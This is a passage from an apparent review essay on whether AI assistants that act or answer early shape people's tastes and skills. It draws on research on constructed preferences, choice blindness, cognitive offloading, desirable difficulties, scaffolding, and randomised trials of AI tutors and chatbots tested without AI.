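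Not every provider would want this. In the model, a monopolist that knows nothing about its customers' tastes does best by offering familiar combinations if it expects customers to be disappointed, and unfamiliar ones if it expects them to be pleasantly surprised. Della Lena and colleagues did not test the model on people, but illustrate it with 680 films, treating actors as the goods and box-office takings as a measure of the audience's enjoyment. Daniel Radcliffe and Rupert Grint had appeared in exactly the same films in the data, so there was no way to separate their contributions.

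People can also narrow their experience on their own. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) simulated users choosing from a very large catalogue. When users liked an item, they expected more from similar items and felt surer about them, so they kept choosing similar items. The more cautious they were, the more similar their choices. Recommendations gave them information about how much people in general value each item, which led them to explore more widely. But because everyone's recommendations drew on the same information, users' choices became more like each other's. The simulation gives some support to the idea that an assistant can widen a person's experience, at least if that person would otherwise have chosen cautiously.

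### Preferences made on the spot

All these models assume there is a true value to find. Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), and James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne, in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (1998), argue that often there isn't. They say people seldom have a complete ranking in advance. People form one when they need it, and the result depends on how someone asks the question and what other options are available. In a classic demonstration, people choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but then put a higher price on the second bet.

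In *Preference Change through Choice*, Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) describe a survey in which 61.5% of people picked preparing their children for life from a list as the most important thing to them. When the question had no list, only 4.6% gave an answer of that kind. They also describe an experiment in which thinking about the digits of their social security number affected how much people said they would pay for things such as a bottle of wine. People then tend to make later choices consistent with an arbitrary starting point like this, so they can appear to have firm tastes. An assistant's first shortlist might have a similar effect if it gives the newcomer a figure for what a good flat costs.

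Inconsistent answers don't prove that people had no preference beforehand. The survey list may have reminded them of something they already cared about. Della Lena and colleagues point out that a perfectly rational learner whose experiences mixed several things together would also value things differently in different contexts. An experiment in which choosing changes what someone likes would be better evidence that people construct their preferences.

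### Whether choosing something makes people like it more

In 1956 Jack Brehm asked people to rate a set of items, choose between two of them and rate them all again. In studies of this kind, when the two items start with similar ratings, the chosen one's rating tends to go up and the rejected one's down. For half a century psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes preferences. They usually explained it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having turned down something good, which people relieve by deciding that it wasn't so good after all.

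Chen and Risen (2010) showed that the same result would appear even if nobody's liking had changed. Suppose someone rates two flats 7 out of 10, but their actual liking is 6.5 for the first and 7.5 for the second, as often happens because ratings are imprecise. Asked to choose, they will probably take the second flat because they like it more. When they rate the flats again, the ratings will on average be 6.5 and 7.5. The chosen flat's rating has gone up and the rejected one's has gone down, but the choice only revealed a preference they already had.

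Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, tested this with simulated participants whose tastes never changed. Across 10,000 simulated experiments, the ratings of chosen items still rose relative to those of rejected ones. The effect almost disappeared when the choice was easy, because the first ratings had already shown which item was better. Dissonance theory also predicts a smaller effect for easy choices, since they cause little discomfort. Psychologists had compared hard and easy choices to support the theory, but that comparison couldn't distinguish it from the statistical artefact. Izuma and Murayama conclude that researchers should stop using the original design and re-establish its findings.

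In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan tested whether choosing changes preferences by using a choice that couldn't reveal an existing one. They told participants that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too fast to see consciously, and asked them to choose one. The screen showed only nonsense words, so there was nothing to choose between. The researchers then revealed two destinations and marked one as the participant's choice. Participants later rated that destination higher than they had before, although they did not rate the other one lower.

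The same study had a condition in which a computer made the decision. *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, a later study of faces, reports that liking in the earlier study rose only when participants believed they had chosen, not when they believed the computer had. This condition is the closest any of these experiments comes to an assistant acting first. But the computer had no information about the participants, who were given no reason to trust it and never went on the holidays.

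Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, propose that a choice can change much more than how a person values the chosen option. In their model, a person has an ideal value for each feature of an option, such as a beer's bitterness or the colour of its label. After each choice, these ideals move towards the chosen option's features, and the person pays more attention to the features that distinguished it from the rejected option. A few accidental early choices can then lead to a strong preference. In one simulation, a simulated chooser started with no preference between two kinds of product and, after thousands of choices, preferred the kind it had happened to pick early on.

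They tested this on political views, which are mostly a matter of judgment. The 953 American participants voted for one of two invented candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. The candidates then revealed opposite, randomly assigned positions on abortion, immigration or trade. On a scale from 1 to 100, where higher numbers meant more agreement with the right-wing position, the median answer was 56 among people whose candidate took that position and 39 among the others. The random assignment avoids the problem Chen and Risen raised. Most of the effect came from people who identified as Republicans, and the change among Democrats was too small to be statistically reliable. Because the question asked how far participants agreed with "your candidate's" opinion, some may have been showing loyalty without having changed their minds.

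### Choices that people never made

Johansson, Hall and their collaborators have used magic tricks to study the same question. In the original experiment, participants looked at two photographs of faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In some trials, the photograph showed the face they had rejected. Most participants didn't notice, and many explained a choice they had never made, sometimes by mentioning features that only the rejected face had. The researchers call this choice blindness.

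The effect extends beyond photographs. At a supermarket stall, shoppers sampled two jams or two teas and picked one. They then sampled what they thought was their choice again and explained why they preferred it, but the researchers had switched it using a jar with a hidden compartment. Overall, shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. They detected fewer than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

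Johansson and colleagues later showed people the same pairs of faces again. People repeated their original choice 93% of the time when the photographs had not been swapped, but only 56% of the time when they had. Participants also rated the faces they thought they had chosen above the ones they had really chosen, and still did so when they later saw each face on its own. The researchers decided which choices to reverse, so Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply. Comparing the faces can't explain the change either, because participants had preferred the other face when they compared them. They seem to have come to like the face more because they believed they had chosen it.

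This can also happen with choices that people care about more than photographs of strangers. Johansson and colleagues tested voters in the last weeks of the 2010 Swedish general election campaign. Participants said which of the two rival coalitions they meant to vote for and gave their views on 12 campaign issues. The experimenter secretly altered the answers to favour the other side, then asked participants to explain some of them and helped them add up the score. Participants noticed only 20% of the altered answers. When asked again about their vote, 10% switched sides and another 22% went from firmly supporting one coalition to being undecided. Participants stated these new intentions a few minutes later, and the researchers did not find out how anyone voted.

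### When an assistant chooses first

People who can't decide between two options sometimes flip a coin, and discover from their disappointment that they wanted the other one. *Catalyzing Decisions* (Jaffé, Reutner and Greifeneder, 2019) found that flipping a coin strengthens people's feelings about a decision. A strong reaction can't prove that they already had a leaning before the flip, since it might have formed as the coin landed. But the holiday experiment gives some reason to think the leaning came first, because people didn't like an option more when they attributed the result to something other than themselves.

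An assistant's draft could work in the same way. If the newcomer reads a polite refusal of the second job offer and feels disappointed, they have learned something useful, as long as they haven't sent the draft and feel free to discard it. The analogy is imperfect because people don't expect a coin toss to identify the better choice, whereas someone who trusts their assistant may put their disappointment down to nerves and send the refusal anyway.

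The discovery and construction accounts make different predictions about early action. If the newcomer's tastes already exist, as the discovery account holds, learning them depends on what the newcomer experiences, not on who booked the table. An assistant can therefore reduce or increase the information they get, depending on what it books. It may even explore more efficiently than they could, because it can use data on what other people enjoyed to skip the least promising places. The comics study fits this account, since people who picked the series themselves remembered their ratings no better than people for whom an algorithm picked.

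If choosing helps to form a preference, two newcomers could eat the same fifty dinners and end up with different tastes because only one believed they had chosen the restaurants. The holiday experiment suggests that when the assistant openly makes the booking, the newcomer won't gain the extra liking for a restaurant that comes from having chosen it. Research on choice blindness suggests that if the newcomer taps "approve" on the assistant's suggestion and later remembers the decision as their own, they might grow to like whatever the assistant picked. Experiments with AI agents that choose films and books are closer to this situation than the holiday experiment, which used names on a screen.

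The accounts also imply different remedies. Someone who missed the chance to discover their preferences can still do so once the assistant is gone, by trying the places it never booked. But if an assistant's first shortlist created the newcomer's love of balconies, they have no earlier preference to recover. Visiting flats with gardens might change their mind, but that would also be a new preference, and these experiments can't settle the philosophical question of whether either is truly their own.

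## Earlier research on help, effort and learning

When the newcomer asks an assistant whether a rent is fair, the question has a right answer, and working it out alone might have made similar questions easier later. Psychologists and education researchers were studying how help affects memory and skill long before AI assistants existed. Nearly all of their experiments use tasks with right answers, so the results apply to judgment, but to preference only by inference.

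### What people forget when something else remembers it

In *Cognitive Offloading*, Risko and Gilbert (2016) use the term for behaviour as different as tilting your head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder. People offload more when they have more to remember and when they doubt their own memory, even if the doubt is unjustified.

The help is often very useful. In experiments by Gilbert and other colleagues, people dragged numbered circles to the bottom of a screen but had to remember to drag certain circles elsewhere. They forgot roughly 45% of those circles when they relied on memory and roughly 5% when they used reminders.

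But people also use reminders when they would do better without them. Suppose someone remembers 55% of the special cases unaided and earns 10 points for each. With reminders they would remember them all but earn only 5 points each. Relying on memory is better because it earns an average of 5.5 points per case. Given choices like this, participants picked reminders too often. Paying them for good performance reduced this bias but didn't remove it, which suggests that they were partly avoiding mental effort.

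Offloading can also become a habit. *Get the unbalance right*, which covers how offloading in one task carries over to another, notes that people offload more if they were previously allowed to. Storm, Stone and Benjamin gave people hard trivia questions and let some search the internet, while others had to rely on memory. Everyone then got easier questions and could search if they liked. According to PsyBlog's *What The Internet Is Doing To Human Memory*, 30% of those who had searched earlier didn't try to answer a single easy question from memory.

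Those people may still have known the answers. Scarampi and Gilbert found that using reminders did not affect people's unaided memory afterwards, at least in the short term. Risko, quoted by Technology Networks in 2016, said there was little research on the long-term effects of offloading.

There is better evidence that people forget the particular things they offload. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, asked 172 students to copy patterns of 12 pictures on a tablet by dragging each picture to its place in an empty grid. The students could switch between the original and their copy as often as they liked, but couldn't see both at once. Looking at the original more often let them hold fewer pictures in mind at a time. For half the students, the original took two seconds to open.

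Students with instant access looked at the original 3.6 times per pattern, compared with 2.3 times for those who had to wait. They were just as accurate and worked faster, taking 49 seconds per pattern, excluding waiting time, while the others took 55. The researchers then surprised everyone with a test of rebuilding the patterns from memory. Students with instant access put 5.9 of the 12 pictures in the right place, compared with 7.1 for those who had to wait.

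In another experiment, with 172 new students, Grinschgl and colleagues let half of the students place only one picture per look, which made them offload as much as possible. They also told half of each group that a memory test was coming. The table shows how many of the 12 pictures students later put in the right place.

| | Didn't know about the test | Knew about the test |
|---|---|---|
| Could place as many pictures per look as they liked | 4.7 | 5.2 |
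| Could place only one picture per look | 1.8 | 4.2 |

Forced offloading harmed learning most when students had no reason to learn the patterns. Students who were forced to offload but knew about the test made up most of the loss, although they were still somewhat worse at recognising which pictures had appeared. They also spent 10 seconds longer on each pattern than those who were forced to offload and didn't know about the test. Likewise, the newcomer might learn a good deal about the housing market from an assistant's shortlist if they expect to search alone next year and study the listings with that in mind. Someone who expects to always have the assistant has less reason to study them.

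Offloading could also free people to remember other things. Storm and Stone found that people who saved one list of words remembered a second, unsaved list better. This benefit may depend on the kind of test. One experiment in *Digital amnesia*, a study of screenshots, found no such benefit when people had to recognise saved and unsaved items mixed together.

An external record can change what people remember. In *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, researchers secretly added items to records participants had made. Participants rarely noticed and often remembered the added items as real. This resembles the choice blindness experiments, in which people defended answers they had never given.

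### Why easy practice can teach less

In *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, Bjork and Bjork (2011) argue that every memory has two strengths. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind now, which depends heavily on recent use and on cues in the surroundings. Storage strength is how firmly it is connected to other things the person knows. The newcomer can recall the door code of their temporary flat instantly because its retrieval strength is high, but will probably forget it within weeks of moving out because its storage strength is low. They may need a moment to recall the name of a primary school teacher, yet remember it for life.

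In this theory, what someone can do at a given moment depends entirely on retrieval strength. Storage strength slows forgetting and makes relearning faster. Bjork and Bjork (2023), in *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction*, assume that people never lose storage strength, so a forgotten name is still stored even though they can't recall it.

Practice adds little to storage strength when the material already comes easily to mind. Some forgetting between practice sessions therefore makes the next session more useful. The Bjorks use the term "desirable difficulty" for a condition that makes practice harder now but improves later memory or skill. Spacing is one example, because someone who studies on three separate days has to recall what they have partly forgotten. Cramming for the same number of hours can produce a good exam result, but most of the material soon becomes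 hard to remember.

Mixing different kinds of practice problems has a similar effect. In an experiment by Rohrer and Taylor, people learned formulas for the volumes of unusual solids, practising either one type at a time or with the types mixed. A week later, those who had mixed the types solved 63% of new problems, while the others solved 20%.

Shea and Morgan found the same with movements. Their participants practised knocking down small barriers in three different sequences, 18 times each. Those who practised one sequence at a time improved faster, so the practice results alone would have favoured that method. But when the researchers tested the sequences in random order ten days later, this group performed as if they had learned almost nothing, and those who had practised in random order did far better.

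The generation effect is the finding closest to early action. People remember an answer better if they produce it themselves than if someone shows it to them. The Bjorks warn that if you look up something you could have worked out, "you rob yourself of a powerful learning opportunity". Retrieving something learned earlier has a similar benefit, and can improve long-term memory more than rereading does, even without feedback. Kornell, Hays and Robert Bjork found that people could learn more from studying an answer if they had first tried to give it, even when that attempt was certain to fail.

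Learners often can't feel these benefits. Kornell and Bjork showed people six paintings by each of 12 artists, then asked them who had painted some new works. People did better when the artists had been mixed together than when they had seen one artist at a time, but even after the test, most believed that seeing one artist at a time had worked better. Learners also tend to take effort as a sign that they are learning poorly. *The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes*, by David, Biwer and colleagues, cites an earlier meta-analysis that found a correlation of −0.35 between how much effort people felt and how well they thought they were learning. A user's sense that they are learning a lot from an assistant is therefore weak evidence that they are, and researchers need to test users without the assistant, preferably after a delay.

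The Bjorks say a difficulty is undesirable if the learner doesn't have the knowledge to deal with it, so difficulty is not good in itself.

### Feedback after every attempt

According to the guidance hypothesis, which Salmoni and colleagues published in 1984, frequent feedback can improve performance during practice but leave people dependent on it. For example, a golfer who can't see where the ball stops might depend on a coach to call out how far it missed the hole. If the coach does this after every putt, the golfer can keep correcting their aim without paying much attention to how each stroke felt, and may putt well in practice but badly once the coach leaves. Physical guidance could have the same effect, since a golfer whose coach steers the club rarely feels a mistake or has to correct one.

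As McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021) explain in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, the hypothesis predicts that people who get feedback after every attempt will do better in practice than people who get it less often, but will learn less. Researchers call this a reversal effect, and textbooks present it as a basic principle of motor learning.

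The evidence for it is weaker than that suggests. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) analysed the research and found no general reversal effect. The effect appeared only with particular laboratory tasks, after extensive practice, and when people were learning to adjust a movement, such as how far or how hard to make it. A later preregistered analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, found no significant change in the effect of less frequent feedback between tests given immediately after practice and tests given about a day later. In the experiment reported in *Autonomy support and reduced feedback frequency have trivial effects on learning*, people putted without seeing the results, which is almost exactly the golfer's situation. Giving them feedback less often made almost no difference.

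The guidance hypothesis is therefore a poor basis for predicting that people will do badly once an AI assistant is gone. The same research also gives no strong reason for constant feedback, and Marschall and colleagues conclude that learners don't need feedback after every attempt.

### How a good tutor helps

The idea of scaffolding comes from a 1976 study by Wood, Bruner and Ross, in which a tutor helped 30 children aged three to five build a pyramid from 21 blocks. The tutor let the children do as much as they could, tried verbal help before stepping in, and chose what to do next based on whether the child had succeeded or failed.

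The University of Delaware's *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* lists six things a tutor does to help a child with a task. The tutor gets the child interested, simplifies the task to steps the child can manage, and keeps them working towards the goal. The tutor also points out how the child's attempt differs from the correct solution, keeps frustration and risk under control, and demonstrates an ideal version. An AI assistant that just gives a finished answer does only the last of these.

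Wood and Wood (1999), in *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring*, describe a rule for when a tutor should give more or less help. When the learner is in trouble, the tutor helps at once, and if that doesn't work, gives more explicit help. After about three hints, the tutor supplies the answer or demonstrates the next step. Whenever the learner succeeds, the tutor gives less help. This withdrawal, called fading, gradually transfers responsibility for the task to the learner.

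Wood and Wood built these rules into a computer program that taught algebra. It had five levels of help, from a signal that an answer was right or wrong to a demonstration of the next step. If a pupil succeeded after a level 3 hint, the next hint they asked for was at level 2. If they asked for more help instead, they got level 4.

The program could not see when a pupil looked puzzled, as a human tutor can, so it waited for pupils to ask for help. Wood and Wood recognised a risk in this, because earlier research had found that weaker learners were less likely to realise they needed help, or more reluctant to ask for it. Waiting for a request lets learners decide when to get help, but it may work worst for those who need help most.

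### When early help is right

Someone who has never multiplied out brackets may get very little from staring at (x + 3)². A worked example shows them every step:

(x + 3)² = x² + 3x + 3x + 9 = x² + 6x + 9.

The next example might leave the final line blank, and the one after that might also leave out the middle terms, until the learner gets only the question. This help is a kind of early action because it comes before the learner has tried anything, but it builds the knowledge the learner needs to work alone.

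The usual explanation concerns working memory, which can hold only a few things at once. *The Expertise Reversal Effect (2003)*, a summary of an influential paper, explains that novices have no schema, or mental framework, for organising a new kind of problem, so they are easily overloaded without guidance. More expert learners already have a schema, so the same guidance gives them redundant information to process and can get in their way. Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod tested this expertise-reversal effect in a 2025 meta-analysis of 60 studies, with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants, described in Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more help, and learners who already knew a lot did better with less.

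Wood and Wood found a similar pattern among 42 pupils aged 14 and 15 who used their algebra program. Among the 20 who started with less knowledge, those who made more errors did worse later at expanding (x + n)², with a correlation of −0.51 after adjusting for prior knowledge. Those who tended to ask for help instead of risking an error did better. Among the 22 who knew more, errors had almost no correlation with later performance (0.04).

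The sample was small, and the difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Because pupils decided when to ask for help, those who asked may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. Pupils who waited longer before asking also tended to learn more, so the results don't favour asking immediately.

Researchers disagree most about whether novices should struggle with a problem before anyone teaches them how to solve it. Manu Kapur calls this approach "productive failure" when it succeeds. Students try a problem they can't yet solve, and a teacher then explains the method. Supporters argue that a failed attempt shows students what they don't know and which features of the problem matter, so they learn more from the explanation. Critics, including John Sweller, who developed cognitive load theory, argue that searching for a solution uses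 up the working memory novices need for learning, and that teaching should come first.

Both sides expect students to get an explanation, and they mostly disagree about whether it should come before or after students try the problem. The Bjorks' evidence that failing a test can improve later study supports trying first. Wood and Wood's less knowledgeable pupils made errors, which supports explaining first, though they made them during a lesson and had no separate stage of struggling beforehand. What happens after a mistake also matters. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) found that students learned more from examples containing errors when someone explained the errors or prompted the students to explain them.

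Even when the early help is right, the tutor still has to decide when to withdraw it. *The value of fixed versus faded self‑regulatory scaffolds* (Gidalevich and Kramarski, 2018) reports an experiment on fourth-grade mathematical problem solving that compared prompts that stayed the same with prompts that were gradually withdrawn. Children whose prompts were withdrawn made better sense of the problems, especially in the long term, but were no better at judging whether their solutions were correct.

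Larger reviews do not show that fading generally helps. *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2017) combined 333 results from 144 experiments in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Computer scaffolding improved learning by an average of 0.46 standard deviations (SD). If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with scaffolding would do better than about 68% of students without it. The benefit didn't depend on whether the help faded, increased, did both or stayed the same.

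Only 12 of the 333 results came from scaffolds that faded without adding help when students struggled, and 43 came from scaffolds that did both. With so few results, the meta-analysis could easily have missed a moderate benefit from fading. It also covered only cognitive outcomes, so fading might still affect motivation or independence.

How help is reduced may matter too. *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics*, an earlier analysis of 35 studies by Belland, Walker and colleagues, found that adjusting help to students' performance worked better than withdrawing it on a fixed schedule. *A pilot meta-analysis of computer-based scaffolding in STEM education* found that even leaving the help in place worked better than a fixed schedule. A fixed schedule can take help away from students who still need it. The larger 2017 analysis did not confirm that the basis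 for adjusting help made a difference, but it does not support removing help simply because time has passed.

These averages also don't apply to every kind of AI help. The scaffolds in the 2017 analysis supported students while they worked out their own solutions to complex problems. An assistant that produces the solution for them gives a different kind of help. Randomised trials with AI tutors and chatbots have since tested both kinds.

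### What might carry over to tastes

Some of the newcomer's decisions resemble school problems. For example, the newcomer could estimate the rent of each flat before the assistant shows it, and the listing would correct them. The generation effect gives good reason to expect them to learn more this way than by reading the rents. None of these experiments tested whether people came to know their own tastes, so applying the research to preferences requires more guesswork, and the rest of this section is inference.

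The biggest obstacle is that nobody can check another person's tastes against a correct answer. *Fading distributed scaffolds* notes that the 1976 account of scaffolding required a tutor to have both a "theory of the task" and a "theory of the tutee". An algebra tutor knows that (x + 3)² does not equal x² + 9, so they can spot the mistake, give a hint and withdraw once the learner succeeds. An assistant that sees the newcomer order lamb for the fifth time can't tell whether they have found their favourite dish or just stopped trying others. Early acceptances of the assistant's suggestions are also weak evidence of the newcomer's tastes, as the recommendation model showed.

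The newcomer could check some of their judgments by predicting how much they will enjoy a dish, eating it and comparing the prediction with the experience. The assistant could then give less help as the predictions improved, much as a tutor does. But this only tests what they know about dishes they go on to eat.

A problem with predicting a preference is that the prediction might change it. The newcomer might like the lamb more because they predicted they would love it, whereas a wrong guess about (x + 3)² doesn't change the right answer.

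The research on memory probably carries over better. Someone who can't remember what they ate, or what they disliked about it, will struggle to learn from the meal. If an assistant records every dinner and rating, the newcomer has less reason to remember them and might not notice if the record were wrong. The study of comics found no clear memory advantage from choosing, but participants still read and rated the comics even when an algorithm chose them.

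People might also mistake ease for self-knowledge, as learners mistake it for learning. After a year of good dinners that took no effort to find, the newcomer may feel sure of their own tastes, when they know only that they like what the assistant books. The guidance hypothesis, which has weak evidence behind it, is also less relevant here because a diner can taste the food, unlike a golfer who can't see the ball and needs someone to report the result.

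Expertise reversal is the best argument for early help with preferences. A first-time renter may not know that flats differ in damp, noise and heating costs, so they will list very few things when asked what they want. Showing them contrasting flats and explaining the differences could give them more features to have preferences about, as examples and explanations did for the sweater shoppers. The same person might know restaurants well and not need this help when choosing one.

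That would mean giving a lot of help at first and less as the person gains experience, separately for each kind of choice. But it is hard for an assistant to measure how much experience people have of their own tastes. The invented-fruit experiment showed that people can settle into habits before they have tried everything. An assistant that mistook those habits for expertise would withdraw its help too soon.

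## Randomised trials that take the AI away and test the person

An assistant that states the rent of each flat and one that lets the newcomer guess first both end up showing the correct rent. To find out which one teaches the newcomer to judge rents, researchers have to test the newcomer without the assistant. They have run this kind of test with AI in schools, universities, chess clubs and online experiments. They assign the kind of help at random, so a gap on the unaided test is unlikely to mean that one group was more able from the start.

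The tests cover subjects such as algebra, programming and chess. They measure skill, which is part of judgment, and a few also measure persistence. None measures whether people know their own preferences.

### Better practice, worse exams

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tested nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. Some practised mathematics without AI, some with an open chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and others with a guided tutor that used the same model but gave hints from teachers instead of solutions. Everyone then took an exam alone.

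Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reports that during practice the chatbot group scored 48% higher than the pupils without AI, and the tutor group 127% higher. In the exam, the tutor group did about as well as the pupils who had practised without AI, but the chatbot group scored 17% lower. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, convert this loss to 0.19 SD, which is about five percentage points.

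Bastani and colleagues think that pupils tried to use the chatbot as a "crutch". The tutor seems to have largely prevented this, but its pupils did no better in the exam than those who had practised alone, even though their practice scores had more than doubled. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have ranked the tutor first, the chatbot second and working alone last. The trial can't show why the tutor did less harm, because the tutor differed from the chatbot both in withholding solutions and in drawing on teachers' hints.

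Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a larger loss among adults. They asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library and let some of them use AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the AI users scored 0.74 standard deviations lower on a later quiz taken without AI. If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user did better than only about 23% of those who worked without AI. The AI users also didn't finish the task significantly faster.

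AI assistance can cause harm within minutes. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 American adults for three online experiments of about 15 minutes each. Two used fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admissions test. One group had a sidebar with OpenAI's GPT-5, which had been given each problem and its solution, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone got three more problems to solve alone. They could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers. The table shows the results for those last three problems.

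| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI / never had it | Skipped: had AI / never had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with an unaided pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that filter by copying answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, they screened people with a short unaided pretest instead. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

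In all three experiments, the extra skipping is about half as large as the drop in correct answers, so some of the apparent loss of skill may be people declining to try. These adults had presumably learned fractions years ago and are unlikely to have forgotten them in ten minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a problem to take, so that working alone starts to feel harder. They also suggest that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of, which would be a failure to know their own ability rather than their own tastes. The experiments didn't test either explanation.

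### Help at the press of a button

Most chatbots help only when asked, so users have to decide how much help is too much. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a test of how well people make that decision, in which Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani trained over 200 chess students for 12 weeks. Every student got automatic AI tips at key moments, and one randomly chosen group could also request more help at any time. When tested without AI, the students who could request help had improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the others.

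The students asked for help about five times per game in the first week and 11 times per game in the last. According to Knowledge at Wharton, by the end they were asking the AI to reveal the best move every three or four moves. They told the researchers they knew this was bad for their chess. Skilled players overused the help button as much as beginners did. The button hindered highly motivated students' learning less, but they still learned less than they would have without it. The gap remained in tests several weeks after the training.

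Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said pressing it made the training less rewarding. If improvement rose in proportion to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would cut a 64% gain to about 49%. The missed games would then explain just under half the gap, and the rest would come from learning less in each game.

The trial shows that the button harmed learning, but not whether AI itself did, because both groups received AI tips and neither account describes a group that trained without any. Students with no AI might have improved by more than 64% or by less.

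If people ask for too much help when it is free, they might be more selective if each request lost them points. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried this with 124 adults who had to put six objects in order using logical clues. Everyone worked alone at first. Then, for 20 minutes, two of the three groups could ask for the correct position of one object at a time. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request took away 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. Everyone then worked alone again.

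People made an average of 6.7 requests when help was cheap and 3.3 when it was expensive, but individuals varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. On the final puzzles, all three groups placed objects equally accurately, but the group with cheap help took longer. It averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for the group with expensive help and 92 for the group that had never had help. Cheap help may therefore have slowed learning a little, while expensive help did no visible harm. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right and never explained anything, so the result may not apply to chatbots.

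### Trials in which students learned more

Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. About half of them could use ChatGPT. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those students answered about 63% of the questions correctly, compared with 56% for the rest, a gain of 0.27 standard deviations. A week later, they were still five percentage points ahead on a new, unannounced test. The essays they then wrote alone were also clearer and more relevant to the question.

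Cheating may have inflated the first result. Students who had used AI while learning were more likely to break the rules on the test that followed, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for up to about a third of the gain. The experiment also measured only how much people learn in a given time, because both groups spent about the same time on the task, though the students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. In ordinary coursework, many people use AI to finish sooner, and someone who learns 10% more per minute but stops 20% earlier learns 12% less overall.

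An experiment in Berlin tested whether it matters when students get AI help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students 25 minutes with an economics text before a test in which they were paid for correct answers. One group had only the text, a second also had an AI tutor from the beginning, and a third had to read alone for ten minutes before getting the tutor.

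Reading first didn't work better than having the tutor from the start, contrary to what Fischer and colleagues had predicted. Students with the tutor from the start scored 0.34 SD higher than those with only the text, while students who had to wait for it scored 0.13 SD higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The first group consulted the tutor gradually as they read, whereas the students who had waited sent a burst of long questions as soon as it became available.

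This is the most direct evidence here against the idea that early help is always harmful, but it isn't strong. The difference between the two tutor groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the group that waited also had ten minutes less with the tutor. Reading an explanation is also different from attempting a problem, so the result doesn't settle whether novices should struggle before being taught.

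The trials also differ in which students benefited. In Berlin, the tutor most helped students who knew little about the subject and were not prone to procrastination or distraction. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with the lowest college grades or admissions scores gained almost nothing.

Students have also learned more with AI over whole courses. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, helped university teachers build AI tools for their own classes, which had 7,200 students in all. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start at once or wait a term, and compared how each class's results on exams that didn't allow AI had changed from earlier years. The tools raised scores by 0.32 SD, although the data are compatible with anything from 0.06 to 0.59. Hamsa Bastani, who worked on both the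 Turkish and the chess trials, is also a co-author.

The teachers built tools including simulations, role-play with invented managers or clients, and tutors that set practice questions. Most of the tools made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before getting an answer. The trial was too small to show which tools worked. Some of the benefit might have come from teachers thinking harder about their courses, since the teachers of the classes that waited didn't do this until later.

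Contractor and Reyes describe a Sierra Leone trial in which teachers were also in charge. It covered 48 mathematics classes with 1,763 pupils. For eight weeks, randomly chosen classes used the Guided Learning feature of Gemini, Google's chatbot, in half of their weekly lessons, while the other classes carried on as usual. Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 SD higher on an unaided test than pupils in the other classes. *StudentBench* (2026) instead tested AI tutors that planned the lessons, taught through text chat and wrote the practice problems for students preparing for the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. It found that students learned as much from the AI tutors as from human tutors.

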